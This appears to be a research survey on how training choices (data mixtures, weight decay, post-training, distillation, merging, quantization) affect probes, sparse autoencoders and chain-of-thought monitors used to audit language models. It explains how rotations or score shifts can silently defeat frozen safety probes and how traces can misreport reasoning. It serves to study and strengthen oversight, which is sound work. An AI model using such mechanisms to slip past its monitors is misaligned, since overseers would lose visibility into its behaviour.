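# How routine training choices change how auditable a language model is

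## Tools for reading a model's internals and the training choices that affect them

Auditing a language model means finding out what it represents and does, including properties that ordinary benchmarks don't measure, such as whether its internal state separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Auditability is how well people with given tools, access and effort can detect the properties they care about. It depends partly on the tools and partly on the model itself. Developers shape the model through many decisions about training text, optimizer settings and compression, which they make mostly with capability and cost in mind.

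Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis require access to a model's internals, while reading its chain of thought requires only its text output.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from the weights and the input, so they differ between prompts.

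Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention components move information between token positions, and feed-forward components, or MLPs, transform the information at each position. Each component f computes an output from the vector h it receives and adds it back, giving h + f(h). This running sum is called the residual stream. At each layer it has one vector per token position, and the vector's length is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. If the model's state distinguishes French from English, an auditor has to find that distinction among 4,096 unlabeled values, and it is often spread over many of them.

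Most methods for reading a model's internals rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a property (a "feature") as a direction in its activation space. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) review broad support for the hypothesis but also describe an exception. Language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction captures.

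### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one, an auditor collects a few hundred labelled inputs, records the activation vector x that each produces at a chosen layer, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b. The probe's score for a new input is

s = w·x + b,

and the probe flags the input when s exceeds a threshold. The score depends only on where x lies along the direction w. Activations can move a long way at right angles to w and leave the score unchanged.

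Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built probes of this kind for harmful requests, averaging the residual stream over the last eight tokens of each prompt. The training prompts came from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both classes. For example, "kill" appears in a question about killing a Python process and in one about killing a person. Without this overlap, a probe may learn to detect only the alarming words rather than harmful requests.

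How well a probe works at a given threshold is described by its true-positive rate and false-positive rate, which together are called its operating point. Suppose a probe scores four harmful prompts at 2.1, 1.4, 0.8 and −0.2, and five harmless ones at 0.5, −0.4, −0.9, −1.3 and −2.0. With the threshold at 0, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%.

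AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The nine prompts make 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 19, so the AUROC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.5 to all nine would leave it at 0.95, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold would double to 40%.

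A good AUROC shows that someone can read a property off the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input linearly readable.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron (a single coordinate of a layer's activations) often does not stand for a single feature. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a very small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept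 all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, reading along one also picks up a little of its neighbours, an effect called interference.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. Where a probe needs a property that the auditor named in advance, an SAE learns its own dictionary of candidate features from unlabelled activations. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list:

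z = ReLU(Ux + a), x̂ = Dz + c.

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, U and D are learned matrices, and a and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one dictionary feature. Training minimizes the reconstruction error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty on the total size of z. The penalty makes the code sparse, so for any one input, nearly all the entries of z are zero and a few features account for the activation. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. Dictionaries can be very large. Researchers fitted one with 16 million entries to activations of OpenAI's GPT-4.

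The auditor then looks at the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and describes the feature, for example as "program code". Researchers disagree about how far to trust these descriptions. An SAE can split one property of the model across several dictionary entries. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A neat-looking dictionary is therefore weak evidence until someone intervenes on a feature and the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

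### Circuits

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers find circuits by intervening on the model, so the evidence is causal, unlike evidence from a probe.

Ablation, the bluntest method, replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to test how much the model depends on that component. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single neuron reliably detected French text in both a small and a large model. Ablating such a neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion, which shows that the larger model hardly depended on it.

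Activation patching is more precise. In Bereska and Gavves's example, the researcher runs the model on a prompt about the Colosseum and saves the activations, then runs it on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, for which the model predicts "Paris". During the second run, the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the prediction changes to "Rome", that component carries information about the location. Repeating the test across components and connections gradually maps the circuit. This is laborious, and most successes involve either narrow behaviours in language models, such as working out which of two people in a sentence is the recipient, or small networks that do arithmetic.

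### Chain of thought

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought or thinking trace, before they answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of open models in two main versions. The Think models generate a structured trace and then a final answer, while the Instruct models skip the trace to respond faster. Developers want traces because they raise scores on mathematics, coding and other multi-step problems.

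An auditor can inspect a model's reasoning trace with little effort, since the model already produces it and reading it doesn't require access to the weights. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads the trace and tries to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is exploiting a flaw in a test. But training shapes the trace as it does any other output, and a fluent account of how the model reached an answer may be incorrect.

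### From raw text to a base model

Instella-MoE is a useful example because its developers published every stage of its training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 64 feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to six of them. Each token therefore uses only 2.8 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

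Developers first choose the data mixture, the proportions of web text, mathematics, code and other sources. The mixture determines which updates the weights receive, and developers choose it largely by benchmark scores. A training stage that taught Instella-MoE to handle long documents cut its score on grade-school mathematics from 77.1 to 62.8, so the team tried four new mixtures to repair the loss. They kept the one that raised the score to 81.5 and did best on code, and accepted a modest loss on long documents.

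Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens (7.1 trillion here) to make the actual next token more probable. Most developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW, the usual optimizer, does this by subtracting γλθ from each weight after the ordinary update, where θ is the weight's value before the step, γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*). A λ of 0.1 has become a kind of default, and Instella-MoE's pretraining used it.

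When networks were trained on the same data many times, weight decay kept them from memorizing it. Large models now often see their data only once, and engineers use weight decay chiefly to keep training stable. Its older purpose may become important again, since computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a 257-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on only 100 million tokens, a recipe with strong weight decay cut the loss on unseen text from 3.88 to 3.42.

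Dropout, another safeguard against memorizing, switches off a random share of a network's features at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) recounts that the usual rate fell from 50% in 2012 to 10% in early language models such as GPT-2, and that the developers of Meta's LLaMA reported no dropout. In the paper's tests on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, pretraining that went through the data only once worked better without dropout.

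### Post-training

Pretraining produces a base model that continues text. All later training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example prompts with good answers. SFT changes the weights much less than pretraining does. Instella-MoE's SFT used about 2.9 million examples, many with reasoning traces, which taught the model to write such traces itself.

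Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the conventional method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. After SFT, developers train a separate reward model to imitate human judgments between answers, then adjust the language model to earn high rewards while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute because it leaves out the reward model and directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Instella-MoE's developers used 150,000 pairs, each containing one trace from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a far weaker model. Their peak learning rate was less than a thousandth of the one for SFT.

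In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Instella-MoE's RL stage ran for 1,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and a program checked whether they followed instructions such as a required format. RL appeals to developers because it needs only a way to score answers, not example answers to imitate, so the model's answers can become better than those it was trained on.

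### Distillation, merging and compression

Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher". Classically, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which carry more information than the single token that came next. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, made three smaller models this way from Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Making all three took less than 12% of the computation used to make the teacher. Developers also use the word for fine-tuning a model on text that a stronger model wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models this way, using 800,000 samples.

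Merging combines the weights of several models into one without further training, most simply by averaging them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that this works when the models descend from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), because their weights stay close together and their internal units keep corresponding roles. Models trained from separate random starts have their units in unrelated orders, so their average is usually useless. Partway through training, Instella-MoE's developers trained three variants on slightly different data mixtures and averaged them. The merged model scored 80.9 across twelve benchmarks, against 79.7 for the best of the three, and takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

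Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. It rounds every weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. Some methods round the finished model in one pass. Panferov and colleagues added a short distillation phase to let the weights adapt to the grid, and the loss of their base models rose by only 0.1 to 0.2.

Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, again to save memory. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes pruning a model and then retraining it with the original as its teacher. Engineers can also remove whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for removing up to half of them.

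Engineers judge nearly all of these training choices by benchmark scores, speed and memory, and choose none of them for its effect on auditing. They sometimes look inside the model, usually because a score has dropped. For example, preference tuning at first made Instella-MoE less accurate. Liu and colleagues compared runs with and without the mechanism that spreads work evenly over the experts. With it on, 54% of tokens had a different top-ranked expert after tuning. With it off, 5% did, and the accuracy problem went away. If the scores had held up, a large change in the model's internal routing could easily have gone unnoticed.

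## What it means for a model to become harder to audit

A probe that works well on one checkpoint may work badly on the next. Whether that makes the new model harder to audit depends on the cause. Four changes are easy to confuse:

- The information is lost. The activations no longer separate, say, harmful from harmless prompts as well as they did.
- The information has moved. The activations separate the prompts just as well, but along a different direction, so the old probe misses part of the difference.
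- The scores have shifted. The old probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its threshold is now in the wrong place.
- The model does not use the information. A probe can still decode it, but it has no effect on the model's output.

To tell these apart, auditors use a frozen probe and a refitted probe. They train the frozen probe on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to another, while they retrain the refitted probe on the checkpoint they are testing.

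### A worked example

A hypothetical probe gives benign prompts a mean score of 0 and harmful prompts a mean score of 4. Scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2.33, the probe flags 1% of benign prompts and 95% of harmful ones.

With equal spreads, AUROC depends only on the separation s, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Tsatsos gives the derivation. Subtract a random benign score from a random harmful one, and the result is also normal, with mean s and standard deviation √2. The chance that it is positive is

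AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 4 gives 0.998.

### Scores that have shifted

Suppose an update adds 1 to every score. The prompts keep their order, so AUROC stays at 0.998. But the 9.2% of benign prompts that used to score above 1.33 now cross the threshold. On a service with 10,000 benign requests a day, false alarms would rise from about 100 to about 920. A shift the other way is harder to notice because it reduces false alarms. Subtracting 1 from every score cuts the false positive rate to 0.04%, but raises the share of harmful prompts that the probe misses from 5% to 25%.

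The false-positive rate at the threshold in use reveals such a shift. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) recommends running stored benign prompts through the updated model and counting how many the probe flags. This requires no new labels. The paper says a probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less, and it reports both in public model releases. Reinforcement learning can also move scores a long way. In ten training runs in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the average scores of both classes ended on the same side of a frozen probe's threshold, although its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99.

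Choosing a new threshold largely corrects a shift in scores but helps much less when the signal weakens. Varshney (2026) compared the two cases on artificial scores in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. A shift cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55% but did not change AUROC. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened relative to the noise. Varshney suggests regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts to find out which change has happened. In the worked example, adding 1 to every score gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1, whereas a smaller separation would lower the slope.

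### Information that has moved

Now suppose that the difference between harmful and benign prompts rotates 30° away from the probe's direction, with equal noise in all directions. The frozen probe measures only the component along its original direction, so the separation falls to 4 × cos 30° = 3.46, which gives an AUROC of 0.993. A probe refitted on enough labelled prompts returns to 0.998. The gap between the frozen and refitted probes indicates that the information has moved. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses this comparison to distinguish drift from erasure.

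*ARO* (2026) explains why a rotation can, in principle, disable a frozen probe without changing the model's behaviour. For any rotation R, we can replace every residual-stream vector h with Rh and adjust the weights to match, multiplying each matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left and each matrix W that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right. Every component still receives what it did before, because WRᵀRh = Wh and the normalization steps between layers don't interfere with the rotation. The model's outputs are identical, but the frozen probe's score changes from w·h to w·Rh, which could be almost anything. A probe with the weight vector Rw would recover the old scores exactly.

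Refitting works here because a linear probe can combine all the coordinates, which methods that inspect one coordinate at a time cannot do. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the example of a signal that sits entirely in one of two coordinates until a rotation spreads it across both. A linear probe refitted to the pair loses nothing, but an auditor looking for a single unit that represents the property will no longer find one.

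It is tempting to measure movement directly, as the cosine between the old direction and the new one (1 means identical). The difficulty is that auditors estimate both directions from a limited number of prompts. Varshney considers an auditor who splits one model's prompts into halves and takes the difference between the class means in each half. Nothing about the model has changed, yet the expected cosine between the two estimates is only about

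1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/m,

where n is the number of prompts per class, m is the model's width, and ρ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. If ρ is 4, as in the worked example, then 256 prompts per class and a width of 4,096 give κ = 1 and an expected cosine of 0.2. Real classes can lie much further apart. For harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, Varshney found cosines of 0.978 to 0.994 between such halves. A cosine of 0.98 between two checkpoints may therefore be sampling noise. Even a genuine rotation says little about whether the old probe still works, as Tsatsos found in distilled and instruction-tuned models.

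### Information that is lost

If an update halves the separation to 2, AUROC falls to 0.921, and refitting the probe can't help because no other direction contains the missing difference. So if a refitted probe does worse on the new checkpoint than the original probe did on the old one, the activations have become less informative, at least to a linear probe at that layer. The information may still be present in another layer, or in a form that no single direction captures.

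When a probe is refitted on too few labeled prompts, its weaker performance can be mistaken for a loss of auditability. By the same arithmetic as Varshney's, a probe refitted from the difference in class means, with 256 prompts per class and a width of 4,096, would reach an AUROC of only about 0.95 in the worked example, even if the model hadn't changed. A fair comparison requires fitting a probe to each checkpoint on the same prompts.

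The table gives the results for each change to the imagined model.

| Change | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, refitted probe | False positives at 2.33 | Harmful prompts caught at 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.0% | 95% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 9.2% | 99.6% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.993 | 0.998 | 1.0% | 87% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.921 | 0.998 | 1.0% | 37% |
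| Separation halves | 0.921 | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Model stops using the information | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.0% | 95% |

The frozen probe gives the same results for a 60° rotation and a halved separation at every threshold, and only refitting distinguishes them. In both cases, AUROC stays above 0.9 although the probe now misses most harmful prompts. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), which studies changes in the prompts rather than in the model, similarly warns that a single figure at a fixed threshold can't show whether the ranking has failed or only the threshold.

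### Information that the model does not use

A probe's score can't show whether the model uses what the probe decodes, so auditors need to test this with a causal intervention such as ablation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a probe that decodes truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model answers "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

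To ablate a set of features, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and let the model continue. Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%. Any damage to the activations could change some answers, so they also removed random features, which flipped 1%. They checked that the model still answered with a valid "True" or "False" every time. Removing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's score the most, so a large change in the score was a poor guide to a change in behaviour.

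Information that a probe can decode may have little effect on a model's behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on behaviour. The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that, in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, although replacing those activations changed the model's answer.

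An intervention on one checkpoint shows only what that checkpoint uses. To show that an update caused a model to stop using some information, an auditor must run the same intervention before and after the update. This comparison matters most when the auditor wants to predict behaviour. If a model's refusals no longer depend on its representation of harm, a probe for harm can still classify prompts correctly without predicting which ones the model will refuse.

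Similar distinctions apply to other tools. An auditor can compare an old SAE dictionary with one trained on the new checkpoint. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may fail because the reasoning omits a step, has shifted to a style the monitor handles badly, or has little influence on the answer.

### The erosion argument

The concern behind much of this research is that ordinary engineering makes models harder to audit without anyone intending or noticing it. The argument needs four premises:

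1. Auditing tools rely on properties of a model that training does not reward.
2. Routine training choices change those properties materially.
3. Ordinary checks, such as perplexity, miss the change.
4. The change is mostly for the worse and is costly to repair.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, if routine training choices improved auditability as often as they harmed it, auditors would have to check every release, but models would not generally become harder to audit.

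### Whether training rewards what the tools need

Training may not keep a feature where an existing probe expects it, because the training loss depends only on the model's outputs. A copy of the model with rotated internal representations can produce the same outputs, and so have the same loss, even if the probe no longer works on it. Networks with the same outputs can also differ by much more than a rotation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two tiny networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by conventional gradient descent. Each neuron's output can be drawn as a picture, so the researchers could inspect them all. The evolved network was mostly orderly, while the one trained by gradient descent split single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangled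 those pieces with unrelated ones.

However, training may reward linear readability as a by-product. A model needs information about its input to predict text, and its own layers read that information through matrix multiplication, much as a linear probe does. Kumar and colleagues call the belief that good representations emerge with scale "representational optimism", and their skull networks are far too small to refute it for language models. The rotation argument shows only that a model could rotate its representations without performing worse. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, and nothing in particular pushes it toward such a rotation.

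Researchers could directly test whether auditability comes with good prediction by training several models to the same loss with different recipes and fitting new auditing tools to each. If the tools worked equally well on all the models, that would suggest it does. Developers could also reward auditability explicitly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a training recipe that adds interpretability terms to the loss and scores models on interpretability as well as on tasks.

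### Whether routine choices make a material difference

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest reason to think that routine training choices affect how auditable a model is. The researchers gave small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods as well as distillation. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how well interpretability tools uncovered a quirk varied greatly with how the model had acquired it. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, varies its training methods for the same reason.

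However, planting a quirk is an unusual kind of training, and few of the differences were consistent across quirks, tools and models. There is also evidence that fine-tuning changes fairly little inside a model. Tsatsos cites two studies in which fine-tuned models mostly reused the base model's computations. In one of them, the same components did the same job more strongly.

A training choice materially affects how auditable a model is if the effect clearly exceeds the variation between runs and is large enough to change an auditor's conclusion. Even two training runs that differ only in the random order of their data produce somewhat different models. The best evidence would come from comparing models that behave alike and differ in one training choice, with several runs for each option.

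### Whether ordinary checks miss the change

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Like benchmark scores, it depends only on outputs, so it can't detect a pure rotation. Engineers do rotate models. *QuaRot* (2024), for example, rotates a model's activations to remove extreme values before storing its numbers in 4 bits. An auditor who knows the rotation can apply it to the probe as well, but one who receives only the finished model may not know about the rotation. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide damage confined to a few features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) reports cases in which perplexity improved while many SAE features changed.

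When an update destroys information that the model needs, its predictions should get worse and perplexity should rise. It is unclear how closely perplexity tracks the loss of information. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that perplexity put quantization methods in a useful order. However, a rotation trained to improve prediction lowered perplexity from 10.29 to 9.73 while reducing scores on two retrieval tests by 0.062 and 0.066. Developers also run many other checks, and a broad set might catch losses that perplexity, as a single average, misses.

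Researchers could test how well ordinary checks predict audit measures by recording both for many pairs of checkpoints. The most informative pairs would be those whose scores on the ordinary checks barely differ, because developers would release those updates without further checks.

### Whether the change is for the worse and costly to repair

Existing auditing tools are likely to work less well after a model changes. A probe, for example, is fitted to the old checkpoint, so an arbitrary change to the activations is more likely to worsen the fit than to improve it. Repairing the probe means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting it again for every release. Replacing an SAE dictionary or a circuit analysis takes even more work.

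That reasoning doesn't extend to newly fitted tools. Training could make a property easier to decode, and Tsatsos found refitted probes slightly more accurate on successor models than the original probes were on the base models. Repairs can also be cheap:

- Shire and Kim reset a threshold by running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model. In the worked example, moving the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33 undoes the shift completely.
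- Duan learned a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using prompts without labels, so that the old probe could work again.
- The detector in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) needed only ten pairs of examples for each fine-tuned model, and its AUROC fell by at most 0.006.

None of these recovers information that has actually been lost. Shire and Kim also caution that resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but may not restore the share of harmful prompts caught. They add that the stored prompts must resemble those the deployer first used to set the threshold.

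Evidence on this premise should come from ordinary releases, because researchers looking for failures tend to choose updates that cause them. For each release, researchers would have to record whether frozen and refitted tools got better or worse, and how many labels, how much computation and how many working hours it took to restore the old tools to their former accuracy.

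## How data, scale and post-training affect newly trained probes

Researchers have fitted new probes to many models and checkpoints to find out how much of a model's information stays linearly readable. Most of these comparisons suggest that larger models, longer pretraining and supervised fine-tuning make properties easier to read. Reinforcement learning may be an exception, and the effect of the training data is poorly understood.

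### Model size and the number of labels

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how well new probes work on models of different sizes. Publicly available safety datasets did not suit this purpose. On some, a probe scores almost perfectly with only 32 labels, often because individual words reveal the label. On others, the labels run out before the probe stops improving.

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair contains the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and a false version ending in "United States Marine Corps". Another contains a harmful request about which printer produces passable "twenty pound notes" and a harmless one about "stage money notes". The remaining datasets cover sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), violations of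 a stated content policy, and harmful requests hidden in jailbreak prompts or in documents that an AI agent reads.

They fitted two types of probe to 20 base models from five families, using from 32 to a million labels. The last-token probe is an ordinary linear probe on the final token of the prompt at one layer. The CC++ probe reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. They measured probe error as E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 0.

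With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on truth fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. The seven sizes lie close to a power law,

E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Each doubling of the model multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Error fell with size in all five families and on all six tasks, but at different rates. A doubling multiplied the error on truth by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by only 0.93 in Ministral-3. Two of the families supplied just two or three sizes, which is a weak test of any curve.

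E(N) is a floor, the lowest error that a probe can reach on a model of that size. With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N).

The second term is the part of the distance between guessing and the floor that the probe has not yet covered. For truth in Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400. A probe on a model with 7.6 billion parameters should then have an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. Because D is multiplied by √N, probes on larger models need fewer labels. When Wu and Wei fitted each size separately, the probe needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 240 on the 72-billion-parameter model. Last-token probes improve more gradually, so the formula for them raises both B and D√N to a power, which is 0.61 for Qwen2.5.

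Which type of probe works better depends on the number of labels. With 32 labels, the last-token probe's AUROC on the largest Qwen2.5 model was 0.28 higher than the CC++ probe's, and the CC++ probe scored higher only at about 10,000 labels. Last-token probes worked best at layers between 64% and 80% of the way through the network, where their error was 0.018 to 0.085 lower than at the last layer. An auditor who changes the layer along with the model could easily mistake the layer's effect for a change in auditability.

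The reason larger models are easier to read is less clear. One possibility is that their activations contain more numbers for a probe to combine. Width grows from 896 to 8,192 across the Qwen2.5 models, and Wu and Wei found that width predicts probe error about as well as parameter count does. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) warns that an accurate probe is compatible with quite different representations, including a rich set of features from which the probe assembles the answer. But width alone can't explain the results on truth, because the test statements concern relations that were absent from the probe's training labels, and a wide network that had learned no facts would have nothing to generalize from.

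Another explanation is that larger models have learned more facts, so they represent more of the true statements as true. The improvement would then reflect factual knowledge as well as legibility. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, because error fell even faster with model size on harmful requests (α = 0.41), which require little factual recall.

Whatever the cause, the choice of model size affects auditing. By the fitted law, choosing the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 over the 14-billion one to save computation raises the error on truth by about a sixth. A mixture-of-experts model seems to offer a better trade-off between computation and error. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Its last-token error was 0.044, while the family's law gives 0.028 for an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one with 3 billion.

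Auditors can also compare a new model's error with the error the laws predict. When the laws were fitted on a family's smaller models, they predicted the error on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. If a new release had a much higher error than the laws predicted for its size, its developers would have reason to look for the cause in the training recipe.

### During pretraining

Wu and Wei also fitted last-token probes for truth to checkpoints of Olmo 3. The table gives the probes' errors with a million labels. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.18 and 0.056 for Qwen2.5, which come from the CC++ probe.

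| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | not tested |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

During stage 1, the 7B model's probe error almost halved. The model was mainly seeing more text of a similar kind, so this is reasonable evidence that longer pretraining makes truth easier for probes to read. Stage 2 cut the error by another 30%, but it changed the data mixture as well as adding training, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. To separate them, the developers would have to continue training a copy of the stage 1 model on its old mixture for as many tokens as stage 2 used, then fit a probe to that copy too.

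A model also learns facts during pretraining, which complicates any result about truth. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, avoided this problem by testing information that appears only in the prompt. Each prompt assigns a task to each of several entities, adds distracting text and then asks for one entity's task. The pairings are randomized for each prompt, so memorized facts don't help. The researchers trained probes to decode the correct task from the activations at the end of the prompt.

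The experiment used Pythia, a series of open models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy rose from 26% at the first checkpoint to 97% at the last. Guessing among the six listed tasks would give 17%, and the model's own answers reached only 61%. In the 410-million-parameter model, probe accuracy showed no clear rise. Longer pretraining can therefore make information easier for a probe to read even when no factual knowledge is involved, though apparently not in very small models.

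Ravulapalli and Chadha show that the gap between 97% and 61% doesn't necessarily mean the activations contained information missing from the output. Suppose the correct answer is either A or B, and a model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model always answers A, but anyone who can see both scores can always work out the correct answer.

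They tested this possibility by training one classifier on the model's final activations and another on its scores for the candidate answers. On prompts that the fully trained Pythia model had answered wrongly, they detected no advantage from using the activations. The test was small, with 193 wrong answers and 20 training examples per class. Still, it suggests that a highly accurate probe doesn't always justify the trouble of getting access to a model's internals, because the output probabilities might contain the same information.

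### After post-training

Post-training made truth easier for new probes to detect in both sizes of Olmo 3. With a million labels, the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of post-training had errors within 0.002 of each other, so the gain was complete after fine-tuning. The gain was larger when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, the 7B model's error fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16, so refitting a probe after post-training took fewer labels than fitting one to the base model.

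Wu and Wei also found lower error after post-training in Qwen2.5, where each post-trained model's error was 0.60 to 0.87 times its base model's at all seven sizes. Two newer post-trained models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, had errors about 0.005 higher than the law fitted to Qwen3.5 base models predicts for that size. This difference is small, and it is measured against a fitted curve rather than the models' own base versions.

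Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar pattern on their recall task. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with supervised fine-tuning, then stayed about level through DPO and reinforcement learning. The model's own errors on 400 prompts fell from 194 to 58 during fine-tuning, and to 48 by the end of post-training. Both comparisons use released checkpoints, and the stages differ in data, objective and length. The comparisons therefore show at which stage the information became easier to read, but not which of these differences was responsible.

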